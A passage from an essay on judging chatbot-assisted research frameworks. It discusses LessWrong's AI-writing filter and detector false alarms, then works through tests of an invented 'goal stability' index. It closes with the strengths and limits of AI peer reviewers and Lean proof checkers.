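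eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the stricter wording. Readers who had been fooled would assume that any exception applied to them. The main aim was to help people notice when their ideas made no testable claim at all. Another commenter pointed out that even a testable, correct and novel claim can be worthless, such as a count of the people in a particular classroom.

The guide exempts pure mathematics from the experiment, and eggsyntax did not feel qualified to advise on mathematical work. Many chatbot-assisted frameworks consist mainly of definitions and equations, so their authors could easily decide that the exemption covers their work. However, a framework that claims to measure something in a real AI system needs evidence from real systems as well as correct algebra.

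### An author who got no reply

One person read the guide during a project that closely matched its warning signs, and later described feeling "crushed and humiliated". The project combined ideas from several fields in the style of mid-twentieth-century cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. The person believed that the AI had only helped to organise the reasoning, and half-decided that the guide didn't apply.

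The author then wrote to experts, but none replied. The author didn't want to post the ideas publicly in case they were good and someone else took them. Eventually the author decided that writing a paper for peer review was "the only way to free myself," because reviewers would be obliged to make a good-faith attempt to evaluate it.

This author had no colleagues in the field to ask, so only a journal was likely to give a considered answer. Authors can't judge an idea by busy experts' silence, since the experts ignore good and bad ideas alike. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion similarly said of rejected posts that explaining what is wrong with an idea can help its author get unstuck. But explaining the faults in a dozen long posts a day would be nearly a full-time job.

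### Would a filter lose good research?

The strongest criticism of LessWrong's policy came from someone who expected AI to do useful alignment research soon. The critic objected that anyone who spent months guiding an AI to a good result would have to publish it under the same label as the worst submissions. They would also have to persuade readers to look at it, which is a different skill from producing it. The critic wanted LessWrong to judge posts by their content and reward people with a good record, perhaps through a separate credit that they would lose if they posted rubbish. The critic also thought it could be worth letting AI-written posts make up as much as a tenth of the total for what the site would learn.

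A moderator replied that LessWrong restricts the use of AI to write prose but not to do research, and that AI had probably done much of the work behind some of the site's best empirical posts. The moderator thought AI systems could not yet do alignment research on their own, or at least not with fewer resources than an expert would need to check the result and write it up. If that changed, it would probably happen at the AI companies first.

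Mathematical results from 2026 weaken part of this reply, because they show that AI authorship is no longer good evidence that research is worthless. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). If an unknown user had submitted such a paper to LessWrong as an ordinary post, the software might well have rejected it.

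But these results are easier to check than a typical forum submission. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. The other two results had formal versions that proof-checking software could test, so readers do not need to trust the author. No software can confirm that a new score tracks deception or coherence, so readers of a submission that proposes one still depend on someone who understands the work and will take responsibility for it.

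Under the policy, a newcomer with a machine-checked proof could still write a few sentences about it by hand and link to the file. The policy is harder on people who have a sound idea but cannot explain it themselves, including some who write poor English. JustisMills advises these writers to post in imperfect English, because readers now mind it less than a chatbot's style.

### What is known about wrongful rejections

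A filter can mistake human writing for AI writing. Economists who tested four detectors in 2025 found that Pangram had error rates near zero, even on short passages and on AI text that other software had altered to seem human. It was the only detector that could keep false alarms to 0.5% without missing much AI text. At that rate, 500 human-written posts a month would produce two or three false alarms. LessWrong has not announced its threshold, and lowering it will have increased the number of false alarms.

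In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, however, deBoer got the detector to give contradictory verdicts on the same text. It passed AI-written paragraphs as human when he placed them inside human writing, and flagged his own paragraphs as AI-written when he placed them inside AI writing. Both findings can be right, since a detector may do very well on texts that are wholly human or wholly AI-written and still be unreliable on mixtures, which are common on forums. A newcomer to LessWrong also reported that two other detectors had rated three of his own papers as 55% to 70% likely to be AI-written. This is weaker evidence, since LessWrong doesn't appear to use either detector.

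The filter can also correctly flag a post as written with a chatbot and still reject something useful. For example, LessWrong automatically rejected a post that suggested a better name and a simpler score for Anthropic's measure of incoherence. Nobody seems to have estimated how often this happens.

Researchers could use the published list of rejected posts to estimate what share contain a sound new idea. They could take a random sample, rewrite each post in a plain style so that the prose did not reveal it as a rejected one, mix in some accepted posts by newcomers, and ask specialists which ones contain such an idea. Fifty rejected posts would be enough for a first estimate. If the specialists found no sound new ideas among them, the true share would probably be below about 6%. At a dozen rejections a day, that could still mean up to five good posts a week.

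## How to judge a mathematical framework quickly

LessWrong filters posts by how they are written, which doesn't help a reader judge a well-written framework that uses unfamiliar mathematics. The reader may have an hour or two to decide whether such a framework deserves a week of study. First impressions of mathematical work can be misleading, but a few short tests can settle part of the question, and most need more arithmetic than expertise.

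### An equation that meant nothing

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether a meaningless equation makes research look better. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. Each read two published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, announcing a mathematical model and giving an equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

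The extra sentence raised the rating by 4.7 points on average, a modest effect given a standard deviation of 21. The increase was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social science, and 13.9 among those in other fields such as education. The 69 people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the altered abstract 1.3 points lower, which could easily be chance. Only 16 people came from medicine, too few to draw a conclusion. The effect was at least as strong among experienced readers, those who had read more than 100 reports.

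Many alignment researchers have technical degrees, but their training may not help them judge mathematics they haven't studied. Eriksson suspected that people with mathematical training could see that the equation was meaningless, but did not test this. If that is why, training helps readers only with mathematics they know, and a programmer may be no better able to judge algebraic geometry than a sociologist is to judge Eriksson's equation.

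### Mathiness and surface signs

Real mathematics can mislead too. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained of "mathiness", a term they took from the economist Paul Romer for mixing formal and informal claims without making clear how they are connected. Vague definitions can then hide problems in the theory, and nearby equations can make a weak argument look deep. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that his paper needed more equations because reviewers tend to find them convincing. Steinhardt offered a passage from one of his own papers as an example of mathiness.

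Experts also use quicker signs. Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008) lists signs for deciding within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Some concern presentation, such as a paper that isn't written in TeX (the standard typesetting software for mathematics), cites no earlier work, or changes "we show" in the abstract to "seems to work" by the conclusion. Others need more judgement, such as a paper that goes straight into technicalities without a new idea.

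Aaronson thought the TeX test alone caught at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, though it also wrongly flagged two pioneers of quantum computing. He warned that a paper could show several signs and be right, or show none and be wrong. Even experts can disagree about whether a sign is present. One commenter thought a celebrated and correct paper on testing for prime numbers showed three of the signs. Aaronson disagreed because he saw a big new idea in it, which an outsider might well have missed.

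Some of the signs have also become easier to avoid, because a chatbot can produce perfect TeX and a respectable list of references. Their presence is now weak evidence of quality. The warning signs in eggsyntax's guide are easy to avoid too, since an author can delete the word "recursive". More importantly, Aaronson wrote his list for proofs, and a measure can rest on correct mathematics and still not track the property it is named after.

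### An invented index of goal stability

Suppose a forum post proposes an index of "goal stability", meant to measure how firmly an AI model keeps to its goals. The author runs the model on many prompts, records the activations of 100 neurons in one layer, and calculates their covariance matrix, Σ. This is a table with 100 rows and 100 columns. The diagonal holds the variance of each neuron's activations, and the other entries record how each pair of neurons varies together. The index is:

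goal stability = −ln(det Σ)

The determinant, det Σ, is a single number that grows with the volume the activations fill when each prompt is plotted as a point in 100-dimensional space. The author reasons that a model with firm goals keeps returning to similar internal states, so its activations should fill a small volume and the index should be high. The idea sounds plausible and the formula is respectable.

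### Restating the definition

The quickest test is to restate the definition in plain words, leaving out the name. The index is high when 100 neurons vary little from prompt to prompt, or when they rise and fall together. This description doesn't mention goals, so the author must supply evidence that the index is connected to them. The restatement also makes it easy to think of a model that scores well for the wrong reason, such as one that ignores its prompts.

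Sometimes the restatement fails because the definition is incomplete. Lipton and Steinhardt cite "internal covariate shift", which a well-known paper used to explain why a training technique called batch normalisation works. The term refers to changes in the distribution of a network's activations during training, but the paper never specified how to measure them. A later paper nevertheless presented the explanation as well known.

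Restating a definition without the property's name shows which claims rest only on that name. It can't show that a measure is bad, because good measures can also sound unrelated to what they measure, as the height of a column of mercury does to temperature.

### Cases with known answers

The next test is to calculate a case by hand. For two neurons with a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, the determinant is 1 − r², so the index is −ln(1 − r²). This is 0 when the neurons are uncorrelated and about 1.66 when r is 0.9. If the author's code returns something very different for made-up data with that correlation, either the code or the written definition is wrong.

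Extreme cases are often the most useful to check. If one of the 100 neurons is always at zero, its variance is zero, so the determinant of the covariance matrix is zero and the index is infinite. This would mean that a single dead neuron makes the model's goals infinitely stable. The index is also infinite for every model if the author uses 100 prompts or fewer, because the determinant is always zero with so few points.

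Testing a framework on small cases catches mistakes in its formulas and code, as the w² and w⁴ examples can for the local learning coefficient. But a framework that works in small cases may fail in large ones, and a correctly calculated index may have nothing to do with goals.

### A change that should not matter

A third test is to change the model in a way that should not affect the property, then check whether the number changes. Suppose the 100 neurons use ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights and constants that feed into these neurons doubles their activations. Halving every weight applied to those activations cancels the change, so the next layer receives the same numbers as before. The model gives the same answer to every prompt, so its goals cannot have changed.

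But doubling the activations multiplies every entry in the covariance matrix by 4, and for a table of this size that multiplies the determinant by 4¹⁰⁰. The index therefore falls by:

ln(4¹⁰⁰) = 100 × ln 4 ≈ 139

If the author had reported 60 for one model and 20 for another, this harmless change would lower the first score to −79 and reverse the ranking. The two models may have differed only in the typical size of their activations.

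One failure of this kind rules out comparing raw scores between models. A pass is much weaker evidence, because an index that always returned 7 would pass every such test.

### Controls and baselines

A null control takes longer because the reader has to run the code on another network. The obvious choice is a network with random weights, which has no goals. If it scores about as high as the trained models, a high score is no evidence of stable goals, just as the discovery of readable features in random networks undermined some scores for sparse autoencoders. If it scores much lower, the index responds to something that training produces, which could be almost anything. A stricter control is a trained network with no goals in the relevant sense, such as one that sorts photographs of cats and dogs.

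One of Aaronson's better signs that a proof is wrong applies the same idea. If an argument that the logic problem 3SAT takes exponential time works equally well for 2SAT, a simpler problem with a fast solution, the argument must be wrong. A reader can notice this without finding the mistaken step.

For a baseline, it helps that the index can be split into two parts:

−ln(det Σ) = −(ln v₁ + … + ln v₁₀₀) − ln(det R)

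The v's are the variances of the 100 neurons, and R is Σ with correlations in place of covariances. The first part needs no determinant. If it predicts which models keep to their goals as well as the full index does, the rest of the mathematics adds nothing. A behavioural baseline would be harder to beat, such as the share of 50 conversations in which the model stays on its task while a user tries to distract it.

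Authors naturally take more care over their own method than over the one they compare it with. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a study which found that a series of improvements credited to new network designs came from better tuning. With equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Even a fair win shows only that the new measure is useful for that comparison.

### Theorems and their assumptions

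When a measure is supported by a theorem, readers who can't follow the proof may still be able to check whether its assumptions hold for the system being measured. For example, the goal stability index could come with a correct proof that, if the activations follow a normal distribution, the index equals a constant minus twice their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are. But ReLU activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, so they don't follow a normal distribution. Even if they did, the theorem would connect the index only to entropy, and the claim that low entropy means stable goals would still be a guess.

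A method can work even when the theorem offered in support of it doesn't apply. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, included a theorem about convex problems (roughly, those with a single valley to descend). Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Yet, as Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge, Adam performed well in practice. In such a case, the reader should judge the method by its results rather than by the theorem.

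### Use by unaffiliated people

The last test is whether people with no connection to the author have used the measure in their own work. A commenter on Aaronson's post called this "the acid test", as opposed to whether anyone reads a paper or finds it interesting. Searching for such work takes only a few minutes, but it may take years to appear.

The most useful evidence comes from someone who used the framework and would have noticed if it failed. An outsider might use a stability index to choose between two models, then find that the one rated more stable was harder to distract. A citation in an introduction is much weaker evidence. Popularity can also mislead, as it did with automated interpretability scores. A measure published last week will have no outside users, however good it is.

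### What a defender could repair

Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation first would remove the 139-point shift in the goal stability index. This replaces the covariance matrix Σ with the correlation matrix R, so only the second part of the split formula remains, and doubling the activations no longer changes the index. The new index is zero when the neurons are uncorrelated and rises as they become more redundant.

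However, the repair makes the index sensitive to rotation. Where no function like ReLU acts on each activation separately, a researcher can rotate the activations, replacing each with a mixture of several, and reverse the rotation in the weights applied to them without changing the model's behavior. Rotation preserves volume, so the original index stays the same, but the repaired one can change. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have variances of 9 and 1, so the repaired index is 0. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 5 and the correlation is 0.8, so the index becomes −ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 1.02.

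A better repair compares two covariance matrices from the same model, one for ordinary prompts and one for prompts that pressure it to abandon its task. If the original index is 40 for the ordinary prompts and 25 for the pressuring prompts, the drop is 15. Doubling the activations lowers both values by 139, so the drop stays at 15, and rotating the activations doesn't change it either. The drop measures how much more widely the activations spread under pressure.

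Nothing yet connects that spread to goals. The activations might spread because the hostile prompts contain unusual words. A model that refuses in twenty different ways could show a large drop, while one that always gives in with the same sentence could show none. To test the connection, the author could train ten models to stick to a task under pressure and ten to give it up, record a prediction, and see whether the index separates the two groups better than the simple baselines do. Unusual but harmless prompts would be the control. Even a clear success would support the index only for models similar to those twenty. The experiment could take months, far longer than the afternoon it might take to repair the formula.

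### AI reviewers

A reader in 2026 can also ask an AI model to look for mistakes. Before the ICML 2026 deadline, Google offered authors feedback from its Paper Assistant Tool, which processed about 4,500 papers. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) reports that 35.4% of the surveyed authors whose papers contained theory said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Only 869 people answered the survey, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to reply, but the tool evidently found some real errors.

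Tests with planted errors give a better idea of what AI reviewers miss. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers on them. The best reviewer at mathematics found 76% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers and 91% in the machine learning papers. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of all the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's figure to 37.3%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rates are probably out of date.

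AI reviewers often raised false alarms about mathematics. On copies of the papers with no planted errors, software judged 30% of the leading systems' mathematical complaints in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning to be false, compared with 3% of their general complaints. The software also makes mistakes, so these figures are inexact. Even so, a reader who can't check an AI reviewer's objection to an equation should not reject a framework because of it.

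AI reviewers can overlook missing evidence, which is a more serious gap for anyone judging a measure. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. A missing null control is also an omission, but Zubeldia and colleagues did not test for missing controls. It may help to ask the AI directly which controls and baselines are absent, or which changes to the model should leave the score unchanged, but neither study tested this.

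Expert ratings show a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses in AI reviewers. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, compared with 92.3% for those human reviewers.

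Criticisms from pairs of AI reviewers also overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. A second AI opinion is therefore less independent than a second human one, but it can still be worth having, since Litvak's systems caught far more errors together than any of them did alone.

### Proof checkers

Proof checkers are much more reliable than AI reviewers, but their scope is narrower. In Lean, the most prominent one, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Bugs are rare, but Lean's release notes (2026) describe one, fixed in July, that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. According to the LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager*, the person who found the bug used it for a joke proof about a famous problem,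 and anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

A more common problem is that the formal theorem differs from the one the author intended. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, checked five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their software confirmed 398 faults, including false theorems and theorems with contradictory assumptions, which are trivially true because no case satisfies the assumptions. In a smaller, self-published test, igorrivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, found that an automated prover produced accepted proofs for 97.6% of 823 textbook problems, but only 67.3% of the formal statements matched the originals.

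Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning without warning. Lean defines division by zero as zero, and its main mathematical library does the same for the logarithm of zero. In a Lean version of the goal stability index, a dead neuron would therefore give a score of 0 instead of infinity. The author could then prove that the index is finite for every network, which is false under the ordinary definition.

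AI can help compare the informal and formal statements of a theorem. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 197 examples from real Lean projects, and the best model correctly judged whether the two statements matched in 82.7% of them. Answering "no match" every time would have scored 56%. Another OpenAI model drafted the answers, and a person reviewed only the uncertain ones, so the true accuracy may be lower. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to compare statements but checks the proofs mechanically, so the language model's mistakes can't make an unproved theorem look proved.

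*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that formal proof reduces the human's job to checking that the formal statement is the theorem people meant. With a measurement framework, someone must also check that the theorem is about the right quantity, because even the intended theorem may be about the wrong one. For example, a Lean proof could establish beyond reasonable doubt that doubling the activations lowers the index by exactly 100 × ln 4. Lean would still accept that proof if someone renamed "goal_stability" to "neuron_redundancy" throughout the file.
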